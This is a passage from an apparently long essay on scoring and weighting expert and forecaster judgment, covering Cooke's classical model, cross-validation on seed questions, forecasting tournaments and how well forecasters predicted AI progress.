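where r is the share of the question's range that the interval takes up. The range runs from the lowest to the highest value among all the experts' quantiles and the true answer, plus 10% at each end, unless the question has natural limits such as 0% and 100%. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answer "30, 50, 70" scores 0.55. The answer "40, 50, 60", with intervals half as wide, scores 1.15.

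For each expert, the analyst averages the information score over the seed questions and multiplies that average by the statistical accuracy score. Experts whose statistical accuracy is below a cut-off get no weight, and the others are weighted in proportion to this product. To set the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, scores the resulting weighted combination of the experts' judgments on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product.

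A common variant, item weights, uses the information score for each question separately, so experts count for less on questions where they give wide intervals. Analysts can also skip the search for a cut-off and give every expert some weight, which makes the weights "non-optimised".

The combination is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their quantiles would be simpler but misleading. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) shows this with two experts whose 90% intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives an interval from 5 to 6, which both experts think is very unlikely to contain the true value.

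### Three experts and ten seed questions

Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions about percentages. Expert A gives wide intervals, B narrower ones and C very narrow ones. For simplicity, assume each expert's average information score equals the score for their typical answer shown here.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical answer | 30, 50, 70 | 40, 50, 60 | 45, 50, 55 |
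| Truths in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Statistical accuracy | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Information | 0.55 | 1.15 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.456 | 0.452 | 0.003 |
| Weight without a cut-off | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |

Expert C is badly overconfident. Six of the ten true values fell outside C's 90% intervals, and C's high information score can't make up for that. A and B get almost the same weight, because B's narrower intervals compensate for its lower statistical accuracy. With a cut-off of 0.05, C would get no weight.

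Hanea and Nane, who use A's and B's counts as an example, consider both experts well calibrated despite their scores of 0.83 and 0.39, and warn against reading much into such differences. But the weights still depend on the exact scores. If one true value that fell just above A's median had instead fallen below A's 5% quantile, A's statistical accuracy would drop from 0.83 to 0.31, and A's weight from 50% to 27%.

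Real panels contain many experts like C. Of the 530 experts whose results Cooke and colleagues reviewed, about three-quarters had a statistical accuracy below 0.05. In *A novel approach for evaluating contact patterns and risk mitigation strategies*, a study of COVID-19 in English primary schools, 27 teachers answered seven seed questions. One teacher's statistical accuracy was 0.18, and another's was about four in a billion. When scores differ this much, statistical accuracy almost entirely determines the weights.

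### Tests on held-back seed questions

The usual test of the classical model compares its combination of expert judgments with one that gives every expert equal weight. In an in-sample test, the analyst scores both combinations on the same seed questions that set the weights. Performance weights beat equal weights in this test in 44 of 45 studies from before 2006. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison may favour performance weights automatically, because it reuses the questions and scoring formula that produced them.

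Colson and Cooke analysed 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015, with panels of 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. In-sample, performance weights did better than equal weights in all but one study. The combined score for performance weights, which is the product of statistical accuracy and information, was typically 3.4 times the score for equal weights.

The ideal out-of-sample test would use the questions of interest, but their answers rarely become known, so Colson and Cooke used cross-validation. They computed the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions and scored the weighted combination on the remaining 20%. They averaged the scores over every possible split, of which there are 45 when a study has ten seed questions.

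Performance weights scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, this would happen about once in a thousand times. But their score was typically only 1.4 times the other method's, with a range across studies of 0.44 to 7.5 times. Part of the drop from 3.4 may come from the test itself, since scores on two questions can't differ as much as scores on ten.

Performance weights usually scored higher than equal weights on statistical accuracy in-sample, but on the held-back questions they averaged only about three-quarters of the score for equal weights. We can't tell from the test why this ranking reversed. Performance weights still scored higher overall because their information score was twice as high.

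Cooke and colleagues later extended the analysis to 49 studies with 580 seed questions.

| Test | Studies | Performance weights ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Same seed questions, before 2006 | 45 | 44 |
| Same seed questions, 2006–2015 | 33 | 32 |
| Held-back seed questions, 2006–2015 | 33 | 26 |
| Held-back seed questions, extended set | 49 | 42 |

In the extended set, statistical accuracy on held-back questions averaged 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. Cooke and colleagues think the extra information from performance weights is well worth the lower score, because doubling the information score roughly halves the width of a 90% interval. Both averages are close to 0.5, which supports their view. However, each score comes from too few questions to reveal much overconfidence. An organisation that mainly needs its intervals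 to contain the truth has little reason here to prefer performance weights.

Performance weights also improved single best estimates, reducing the error by about 12% compared with equal weights. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 65% larger than taking the median of the performance-weighted combination, and 46% larger than taking the median of the equally weighted combination. Most of the 65% difference therefore came from combining whole distributions instead of averaging medians. Cooke and colleagues made this comparison on the same seed questions that had set the weights.

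The advantage of performance weights over equal weights depended heavily on whether the panel included a good expert. When the best expert's statistical accuracy was above 0.5, performance weights typically scored 2.1 times as high on the held-back questions, compared with 1.2 times otherwise.

Even where the method works on average, the weights from a particular study can depend heavily on which seed questions are used. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. Cooke and colleagues computed weights from all 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and for seven of them, the share ranged from none of the total weight to all of it, depending on which three questions were left out. Cooke and colleagues conclude that cross-validation supports the weighting method but not any specific set of weights.

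In earlier cross-validation, Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights won in nine, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke argue that this test is biased against performance weights, and illustrate this with a coin. Suppose one expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combination gives heads 50%. If the analyst holds back a tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives tails only a 32% chance. Holding back a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favour the expert who gave the held-back result the lower chance. Holding back two questions in ten probably has a similar but weaker effect, so the 26 wins out of 33 may understate the benefit of performance weights.

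### Whether experts differ by more than luck

Performance weights are useful only if experts really differ. Somebody might do well because the seed questions happened to suit them, or badly because of a momentary distraction. To test whether chance could explain the differences in scores, Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 scrambled panels for each of the 49 studies. For each seed question, they randomly reassigned the experts' answers to imaginary experts, so that each imaginary expert had a mixture of answers from different people.

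If the experts differed only by luck, the real panels should look like the scrambled ones. Scrambling a panel of a few good experts and many poor ones produces a panel of mediocre experts. This lowers the average accuracy score, because the poor experts' scores are already near zero. The real panel's average was above the median of its scrambled versions in 42 of the 49 studies. It was in the top 5% in 20 studies, compared with the two or three expected by luck. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the results in about a fifth of the studies.

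This is strong evidence that an expert who does well on some seed questions tends to do well on the others in the same study. An earlier experiment suggests that knowledge of the subject explains part of the difference between experts' scores. Cooke and Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students, and the teachers scored significantly better on both statistical accuracy and information when the questions were technical.

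### When seed questions share a surprise

The statistical accuracy score treats every seed question as separate evidence, but seed questions in one study are often related. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) examined a study of political violence with 21 seed questions. Eight of them asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region of the world. If attacks rose unexpectedly everywhere that year, all eight numbers would be higher than the experts expected. The score would count eight separate errors, although the experts had missed only the global rise.

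Calleo simulated experts whose probabilities were exactly right and counted how often their statistical accuracy fell below 0.05. With independent questions, about 5% of these experts should score that low. With the most closely related questions in the simulation, 14% did on ten seed questions and 68% did on a hundred. Adding questions made the problem worse because they repeated the same unexpected outcome. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them carries less information than about 15 independent questions.

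In three real studies on violence and economics, Calleo's main estimates were that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The exact estimates depended on assumptions about how the questions were related.

Calleo recalculated the experts' weights in 45 published studies, assuming that related questions reduced the effective number of seed questions. With a reduction of one fifth, more than 5% of the total weight moved between experts in 29% of the studies. With a reduction of one half, more than 5% moved in 44% of the studies, and the expert with the most weight changed in 9%.

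The same problem affects any attempt to measure a person's bias. An expert who guessed too low for every region may habitually guess low, or a single unexpected development may have raised the true figures worldwide. Calleo notes that one set of answers can't fully separate the two explanations. A habit may well affect the expert's other judgments too, but there is no reason to expect the surprise to recur in them.

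### Relevant and irrelevant seed questions

All these tests use some of a study's seed questions to predict performance on others. Within each study, one team chose the questions, which share a format and a field and have answers that somebody could eventually look up. Cross-validation therefore tests transfer between questions of one kind. It resembles comparing crowd workers' early and late accuracy on one labelling job.

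Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if the differences between experts came from something specific to the seed questions, the cross-validation results might not extend to the questions of interest. They offer the scrambling test as an answer, but it only partly addresses this problem. An expert who was tired throughout the seed questions, or who knew the database behind them, would differ consistently from the others on those questions but might not on the questions of interest.

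Relevant seed questions can be hard to find, so Hemming, Hanea and Burgman (2022), in *What is a Good Calibration Question?*, tested whether analysts could use questions from outside the field instead. They weighted experts by their performance on relevant questions and, separately, on irrelevant ones, then compared both sets of weights with equal weights out-of-sample.

Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score but not on statistical accuracy, much as in the cross-validation studies. Surprisingly, weights from irrelevant questions worked about as well as weights from relevant ones. Yet in-sample scores did not accurately predict out-of-sample performance on irrelevant questions, and the experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields.

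One explanation for the similar performance is that both kinds of question reveal a general habit, such as giving intervals that are too narrow. Someone who does this on ecology questions may also do it on economics questions, even if they know no economics. Both sets of weights would then remove the same overconfident people.

Another possibility is that neither set of weights identified much skill. Averaging people who disagree produces a wide distribution, so any method that puts most of the weight on one or two people will tend to raise the information score. Suppose one expert answers "5, 15, 25" on a scale from 0 to 100 and another answers "40, 50, 60". Each has an information score of about 1.2. The equally weighted combination has a 90% interval from about 6 to 59 and a score of about 0.36. An analyst who picked one of the two experts by tossing a coin would more than triple the information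 score without knowing anything about either. Concentrating the weight could therefore produce a better combined score with no gain in statistical accuracy, which is the pattern Hemming and colleagues found. Comparing performance weights with randomly assigned weights would help separate the two explanations.

Either explanation is compatible with the failure of the in-sample scores. Comparing two sets of weights shows which does better, while an in-sample score is supposed to predict how well a combination will do on new questions. Suppose two combinations have in-sample scores of 0.6 and 0.5, and both score 0.2 on new questions. The two sets of weights perform equally well on the new questions, but both in-sample scores are far too high.

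Hemming and colleagues advise analysts who can't find relevant seed questions to use equal weights and improve the judgments by other means. Irrelevant questions produced equally good weights, but much of the classical model's appeal is that analysts can use the seed questions to show that a combination of judgments deserves trust. They can't show this if in-sample scores don't predict later performance, and their extra work then produces narrower intervals that are no more reliable.

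The authors acknowledge their study's limitations and call for more research on how the type of question affects the reliability of performance weights. They also see their results as evidence that performance weights have limited predictive power and that people have limited ability to adapt their expertise to new fields. Relevance may still matter even though the study found no appreciable difference between the two sets of weights. The study could have missed a small difference, and the result might not hold for another panel or pair of fields.

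### Performance weights or equal weights

Researchers have argued about performance weights for decades. Equal weights are simple and need no seed questions. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, explain that equal weights work well when a group is diverse, because individual errors tend to cancel out. Groups of 5 to 12 people usually capture most of the benefit. Neither method removes a bias that the whole panel shares, although performance weights can reduce it if some members are less biased than others.

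Defenders of equal weights also doubt that anyone can measure expertise well enough to base weights on it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites a point by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two prominent critics of the classical model, that choosing weights adds its own uncertainty. Research on combining forecasts supports them. In *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, Winkler and Clemen (1992) observe that weights meant to reflect forecasters' accuracy tend to perform poorly in practice, partly because the estimated weights are unstable, a problem the 2018 ice-sheet panel also had.

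Defenders of performance weights reply that the differences between experts are too large to ignore. When most of a panel would fail a basic test of statistical accuracy, equal weighting gives a lot of influence to people with a record of overconfidence. Equal weighting is also a choice that needs evidence. Colson and Cooke suggest that if performance weights beat equal weights in-sample but do worse on held-back questions, the analyst might use equal weights for that study. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues reach a similar view in their 2020 paper. In their case study of the Great Barrier Reef, performance weights could improve the combined judgments, but this was not guaranteed in advance. They think seed questions are mainly useful for showing which combination best represents the uncertainty, even if it is the equally weighted one.

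The two sides also disagree about what counts as evidence. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a reply to Bolger and Rowe's evaluation of his model, Cooke (2015) objected that they had not used the extensive public data on expert performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experimental evidence could determine whether unequal weights are useful.

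Both objections have some merit. The public data contain hundreds of experts, and critics need to explain why performance weighting so often does better on held-back questions. But analysts in these studies tried to choose seed questions that resembled the questions of interest, so the data can't show what happens when the resemblance is poor. An experimenter can vary the resemblance and check the results against known answers. Hemming, Hanea and Burgman took a step toward this by comparing relevant and irrelevant questions.

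Practice varies between fields. *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, a review of expert elicitation in health economics, reports that in most of the applications it covered, analysts saw too little justification for weighting experts unequally. Some also found it unclear how to calculate the weights.

Calleo's simulations suggest that how analysts turn scores into weights matters as well. He simulated panels of eight experts, each with a fixed level of bias and overconfidence, scored them on 20 seed questions, and tested combinations of their judgments on 40 new ones. These faults were the same on both sets, so the simulation assumed perfect transfer. He judged the combinations with a standard measure of quantile error rather than the classical model's own score.

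Non-optimised weights, which give every expert some influence, reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. Weights with an optimised cut-off reduced it by 6% at most, and in one case slightly increased it. The cut-off typically left almost all the weight with one or two experts, which loses the benefit of averaging. In-sample tests can't reveal this problem, because the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the best in-sample score. Correcting the scores for related seed questions made them fairer to well-calibrated experts but didn't improve the predictions.

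The experts were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to real panels. But they show that putting most of the weight on one or a few experts can waste much of the benefit of knowing who is better, even when every expert's errors carry over perfectly. Organisations that are unsure whether errors will carry over have even more reason to combine several people's judgments.

Analysts can also score experts separately in each subject instead of assuming that accuracy in one subject transfers to another. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tested this with panels of language models in place of human experts. When all the models were strong, majority voting and equal weights were competitive with Cooke's weights, which had a clearer advantage when the panel included unreliable models. One overall score per model worked well if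 the model's quality was stable across subjects, but separate scores helped when a model was reliable in only some subjects. The separate scores became more stable with more seed questions (questions with known answers), so an organisation needs enough of these in each subject it wants to score separately.

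## Forecasters scored on resolved questions

Analysts who weight experts rarely learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they test the weights on seed questions they held back. Organisers of forecasting tournaments can instead wait for the answers. They ask hundreds of people about future events, such as an election or the price of gold in three months, and score the forecasts once each question resolves, meaning its outcome is known. Researchers can then check whether the people who did well one year also do well the next.

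### The Brier score and question difficulty

Most tournaments use the Brier score, which was first a measure of weather forecasts. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give the formula for a yes-or-no question as

B = 2(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong outcome scores 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

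Suppose a forecaster gives a ceasefire an 80% chance. They score 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't, where lower is better. If 80% is the right probability, their expected score is 0.32. Giving either 100% or 60% instead would raise it to 0.40, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

The score rewards resolution as well as calibration. If a fifth of the events happen, a forecaster who says 20% every time averages 0.32, while someone who can tell which fifth will happen scores close to zero.

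Raw averages are unfair when people choose their own questions, because some questions are much easier than others. A common remedy is to compare each forecaster with the others who answered the same question:

z = (forecaster's score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

Suppose Anna scores 0.08 on an easy question where the average is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.05. Ben scores 0.40 on a hard question where the average is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.20. Anna's raw score is far better, but she beat the average on her question by only 0.4 standard deviations, while Ben beat the average on his by 1.

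Forecasting a question gets easier as its closing date approaches, so forecasters who join late have an advantage. Tournaments often score each forecaster's current estimate every day and average the results. Item response models, which crowd-labelling researchers also use, can adjust for timing and give more weight to questions that separate strong forecasters from weak ones.

### Whether the best forecasters stay the best

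The best-known evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran. It won a series of tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, launched in 2011. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each season lasted about nine months and had more than 100 questions. Each year, the project named the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters" and placed them together in teams for the following year.

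If those people had merely been lucky, their scores in consecutive years would have been uncorrelated, and they would have fallen back to the average the next year. The top 2% of a large group typically score about 2.4 standard deviations above its average. If the correlation between years were 0.5, they would score about 1.2 standard deviations above average in the second year. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that superforecasters became more accurate and resisted this regression towards the average.

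Luck can't explain that, but the project had also changed the superforecasters' working conditions. Their teams shared more information, discussed questions more and examined their mistakes more thoroughly than ordinary teams did. Their later scores reflect both lasting skill and help from good teammates, so they overstate how well an individual's skill carries over from year to year.

The project also tested whether people could learn to forecast better. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomised trial of a one-hour training module on probabilistic reasoning, avoiding biases, and the "outside view", which means starting from how often similar events have happened. The project's researchers reported that training improved Brier scores by 6–11%. But the benefit may depend on the scoring rule. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues reanalysed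 four years of tournament data with a Brier score that takes more account of time, and concluded that training and teamwork may not improve foresight.

Mellers and colleagues looked for signs that forecasting skill carries over to other kinds of task. They gave two online surveys to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and university students, with 340 people in the first and 343 in the second. In one task, people put numbers on phrases such as "likely" and "almost impossible" in imaginary intelligence reports. A consistent judge should give "likely" a similar meaning whether the report is about a missile launch or economic growth. Other tasks tested whether people could choose the most informative evidence or revise a probability correctly after a medical test.

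Superforecasters matched or beat both other groups. This is some evidence of a general skill, but the test was weak because Mellers and colleagues had predicted only that superforecasters would do at least as well, so ties counted as support. The groups also differed in ways other than forecasting skill. The ordinary forecasters had worked alone without training in probability, and the students were about 17 years younger than the forecasters and had not finished their degrees.

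### Past accuracy and psychological tests

An organisation that needs good forecasters now can't wait nine months to identify them. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) compared two ways to predict who would forecast well: psychological tests taken beforehand and accuracy on questions that had already resolved.

The researchers used data from two seasons of a later IARPA tournament. The forecasters were volunteers in the first season and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers in the second. Before forecasting, they took tests of reasoning, numeracy and knowledge of world politics, and answered questions about their thinking style. The researchers then built models to predict each person's accuracy, adding forecasting records as more questions resolved.

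| | Volunteers, 2018 | Paid workers, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 | 547 |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Differences explained by tests and demographics | 14% | 11% |
| Differences explained with a record on 80 questions added | 57% | 35% |
| Differences explained with a record on 200 questions added | – | 53% |

The percentages refer to lasting differences between people, not to errors on individual questions, which also depend on luck. The figures that include a record cover only later questions and a somewhat smaller group of people.

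Past performance became a better predictor than the tests after only 20 questions had resolved. Among the volunteers, though, the most useful part of that early record was the number of forecasts a person had made, a measure of effort. It predicted later accuracy better than past accuracy did until about 40 questions had resolved. People who made many forecasts were often updating old ones. The paid workers had to make at least five forecasts a week, so they differed less in effort, and for them past accuracy was the best predictor from the start.

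The scoring method also made a large difference. The volunteers' model explained 57% of the variance with scores from an item response model, but only 34% with a simple standardised average of the same 80 questions. Yet when Himmelstein and colleagues used the scores to weight a combined forecast, the more complex methods added little, and most of the gain came from having any reasonable measure of skill.

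The politics quiz was a small test of Cooke's approach, because participants stated their confidence in each answer. Their overconfidence on the quiz did not consistently predict their forecasting accuracy. The quiz's questions were so loosely related to one another that it measured political knowledge poorly in the first season and even worse in the second, which may explain the result.

These results, from two quite different groups of people, show that past forecasting accuracy predicts accuracy on later questions. But the earlier and later questions came from the same tournament and mostly concerned world affairs. Himmelstein and colleagues leave open how well the results would extend to other subjects.

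### A one-hour test of forecasting skill

The Forecasting Proficiency Test is meant to measure the same skill in an hour. Its developers gave cognitive tasks and real forecasting questions to 170 people in a pilot study and 1,194 in the main one. Some tasks were familiar from intelligence tests, such as continuing a series of numbers. Others targeted specific errors in reasoning about probability, such as "denominator neglect", in which a person prefers a 9-in-100 chance of winning to a 1-in-10 chance because nine is more than one. Another task measured how well people revised a probability when new evidence arrived.

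In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) found that scores on the cognitive tasks correlated at about 0.67 with forecasting accuracy in the main study, which corresponds to about 45% of the variance. The full set of tasks took about 103 minutes, but in the pilot study a 17-minute selection did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.70 for the full set.

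The latest version of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (2025) explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy at forecasting a wide range of events. The hour-long test combines carefully chosen forecasting questions with cognitive tasks. Sensitivity to base rates (how common something is) and skill at updating on evidence predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

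The questions in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, vary mainly in subject, with finance, politics, technology and energy among those listed. All the questions in the main study asked for the future value of something already measured regularly, such as the price of petrol, so participants always had a past trend to start from. They gave five quantiles for each question and made their last forecasts a month before the answers came. The 75% is therefore weak evidence about forecasts of events with no precedent, or about judging an argument. Part of it also comes from using some forecasting questions to predict performance on others.

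Merkle and colleagues found that the cognitive tasks are better at separating weak forecasters from average ones than at separating good ones from the best. Gold questions for crowd workers are similarly limited, since they mainly identify the worst workers. Even so, the top 20% of people who took the full test were about as accurate as existing superforecasters. But a third of the superforecasters scored below the 75th percentile, so an organisation that hired only the top quarter would have rejected them.

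### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, covered much more distant events. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some questions would resolve within a few years, and others were about risks by 2100. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025.

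*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a study whose organisers hoped to use accuracy on the early questions to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust. The two groups of participants disagreed, especially about AI, where the specialists were more worried. Neither group persuaded the other much in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

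The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that correlations between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about long-run risks were all close to zero. It concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible.

This finding leaves open whether forecasting skill carries over to distant questions. Nobody knows the right answers for 2100, so the correlations can only show whether accurate people tend to give higher or lower estimates than inaccurate people. Suppose the correct estimate of some risk is 5%. Two accurate forecasters say 4% and 6%, and two inaccurate ones say 1% and 9%. Each pair averages 5%, so accuracy has no correlation with the estimates, even though the accurate pair is much closer to the truth. A correlation wouldn't show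 that skill carries over either, because accurate forecasters who all gave low estimates could share a bias.

The correlations are also hard to interpret because 38 questions give a noisy measure of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest 100 or more for reliable scores. If 38 unrelated events each have an 80% chance of happening, then about 22% of the time a forecaster who says 70% for every event will get a better Brier score than one who correctly says 80%. Related questions make the problem worse, as they did for seed questions about terrorism. Several of the 38 concerned AI, so one wrong assumption about the pace of AI progress could spoil a forecaster's score on all of them.

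Noise in the scores makes real relationships harder to detect. If accuracy had a true correlation of 0.2 with beliefs about a risk, and luck caused half the variation in accuracy scores, the expected measured correlation would be 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 7% of the time, so the result would miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

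The participants were also too similar in skill to provide a good test. The average accuracy of the best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Accuracy and belief could be related across the whole population, but the relationship could be nearly invisible among people the organisers had selected for ability. For example, a correlation of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.28 in a group whose accuracy varied half as much.

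People in the tournament may also have forecast differently when nobody would check the answer soon. Karger and colleagues found that those most concerned about AI risk gave particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. They suggest that people looked more for evidence that confirmed their views as the risk of embarrassment fell. If so, questions that resolve soon would not reveal a bias that appears on distant ones. But the pattern could also arise without bias, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will naturally make ordinary forecasts for next year and dramatic ones for 2100.

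### The record on AI progress

Both groups in the tournament badly underestimated AI progress. The institute took four outcomes that later happened and compared the probabilities each group had given them. Three were scores on standard tests of AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems reached in July 2025.

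| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four, but the results aren't independent, since anyone who expected faster progress would have done better on every one. Judging people only on surprising events also favours those who habitually predict big changes.

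The same habit made the experts less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Both groups were too optimistic about both technologies, but the experts were more so.

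Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working within their own fields were almost equally accurate. Neither group's typical member beat a simple rule that predicted no change, or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. A forecaster who expects little change will score well on such questions without much insight, but will make large errors when something does change quickly. Scoring good and faulty outputs separately reveals an overseer who approves almost everything, but tournament organisers learn only afterwards which questions had surprising answers.

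More recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them in October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were too cautious, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

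Todd also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people's forecasts. AI reached 94% by September 2026. He thinks he gave too much weight to the chance that progress would return to its slower earlier trend, and misjudged how quickly scores rise once they leave the bottom of the scale. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. One person's account of his own improvement is weak evidence, but it shows that quick feedback can reveal a bias, and overseers get no such feedback on a target task.

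Some forecasts were accurate, and others were too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a survey about AI tests in 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, almost exactly right, and forecasts for several other tests were close. The main miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the median forecast was 62% and the result was 82%. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that its measurable predictions had come true at about 65% of the expected pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

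### Scoring forecasts against the consensus

Researchers have looked for ways to score people on questions that will take decades to resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe "proxy scores", which use the Brier formula but replace the outcome with the group's combined forecast. Someone whose forecasts are consistently close to the group's gets a good score. The rationale is that a large group's combined forecast is usually more accurate than most of its members' forecasts. In their review, such measures are generally second only to past accuracy at tracking forecasting skill.

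Proxy scores can be used on target tasks because they require no answers, but using them assumes that the group has no bias. On the Olympiad question, for example, the group's combined forecast might be 2.3%, the figure the superforecasters gave.

| Forecast of Olympiad gold | Proxy score | Brier score after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Almost 0 | 1.92 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.98 |

Lower is better in both columns, so anyone using the proxy score would pick the wrong forecaster. Researchers have tested closeness to the consensus on questions that later resolved and shown that it works as a measure of skill. Using it on unresolved questions assumes that the consensus is as reliable there, which is another form of the assumption that results on known-answer questions transfer to other questions.

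### General skill or knowledge of the subject

One plausible explanation for superforecasters' poor record on AI is that forecasting skill is general but depends on the future resembling the past. Starting from base rates and existing trends works in most fields in most years but fails when a field changes unusually fast. Superforecasters' results outside AI fit this explanation. They matched experts in the experts' own fields and were more accurate than the experts on climate technology, where change was slower than expected.

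The other explanation is that a track record is evidence of good judgment only in its own subject. Superforecasters earned theirs on world politics, and AI experts gave better odds than they did on the four outcomes in the tournament. If so, a good record on elections and wars is hardly a reason to trust someone's view of AI.

But knowing the subject wasn't enough either. AI experts gave the four outcomes an average probability of only 24.6%, and the typical researcher in the 2024 survey badly underestimated progress in mathematics. People who work in a field don't necessarily have a record of accurate forecasts about it. The largest questions about AI also depend on regulation and how businesses adopt new technology, and nobody has a long record in every relevant subject.

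The evidence so far fits the first explanation slightly better, mainly because of the climate results, but those cover only a few questions. A better test would compare both groups on AI questions where little changed and on questions from other fields where a lot did. If skill is general, superforecasters should do well on the first set and badly on the second. If subject knowledge matters more, experts should do better in their own fields whatever the pace of change.

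AI forecasters may make such comparisons easier, since they can answer many more questions than people can. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that the next task is to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. One such kind is the conditional question, such as how a particular election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. If that result never happens, nobody can check the forecast.

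The two explanations also suggest different known-answer tasks for overseers. If skill is general but fails under unusual change, the tasks should include outputs with unfamiliar faults, even if those outputs come from other subjects. If a record predicts accuracy only within its own subject, tasks from other subjects are of little use, and an organisation needs checked examples from the subject the overseer will judge.

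## Experiments on whether overconfidence follows a person across tasks

Forecasting tournaments take months or years, and most of their questions concern world affairs. In a laboratory, psychologists can give the same person several very different tasks within an hour and compare the errors, and they have often done this to study overconfidence. If people who are overconfident about trivia are equally overconfident about everything else, an organisation could measure their overconfidence on any convenient set of questions with known answers.

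### Three forms of overconfidence

In 2008, Moore and Healy separated three forms of overconfidence that earlier research had often treated as one.

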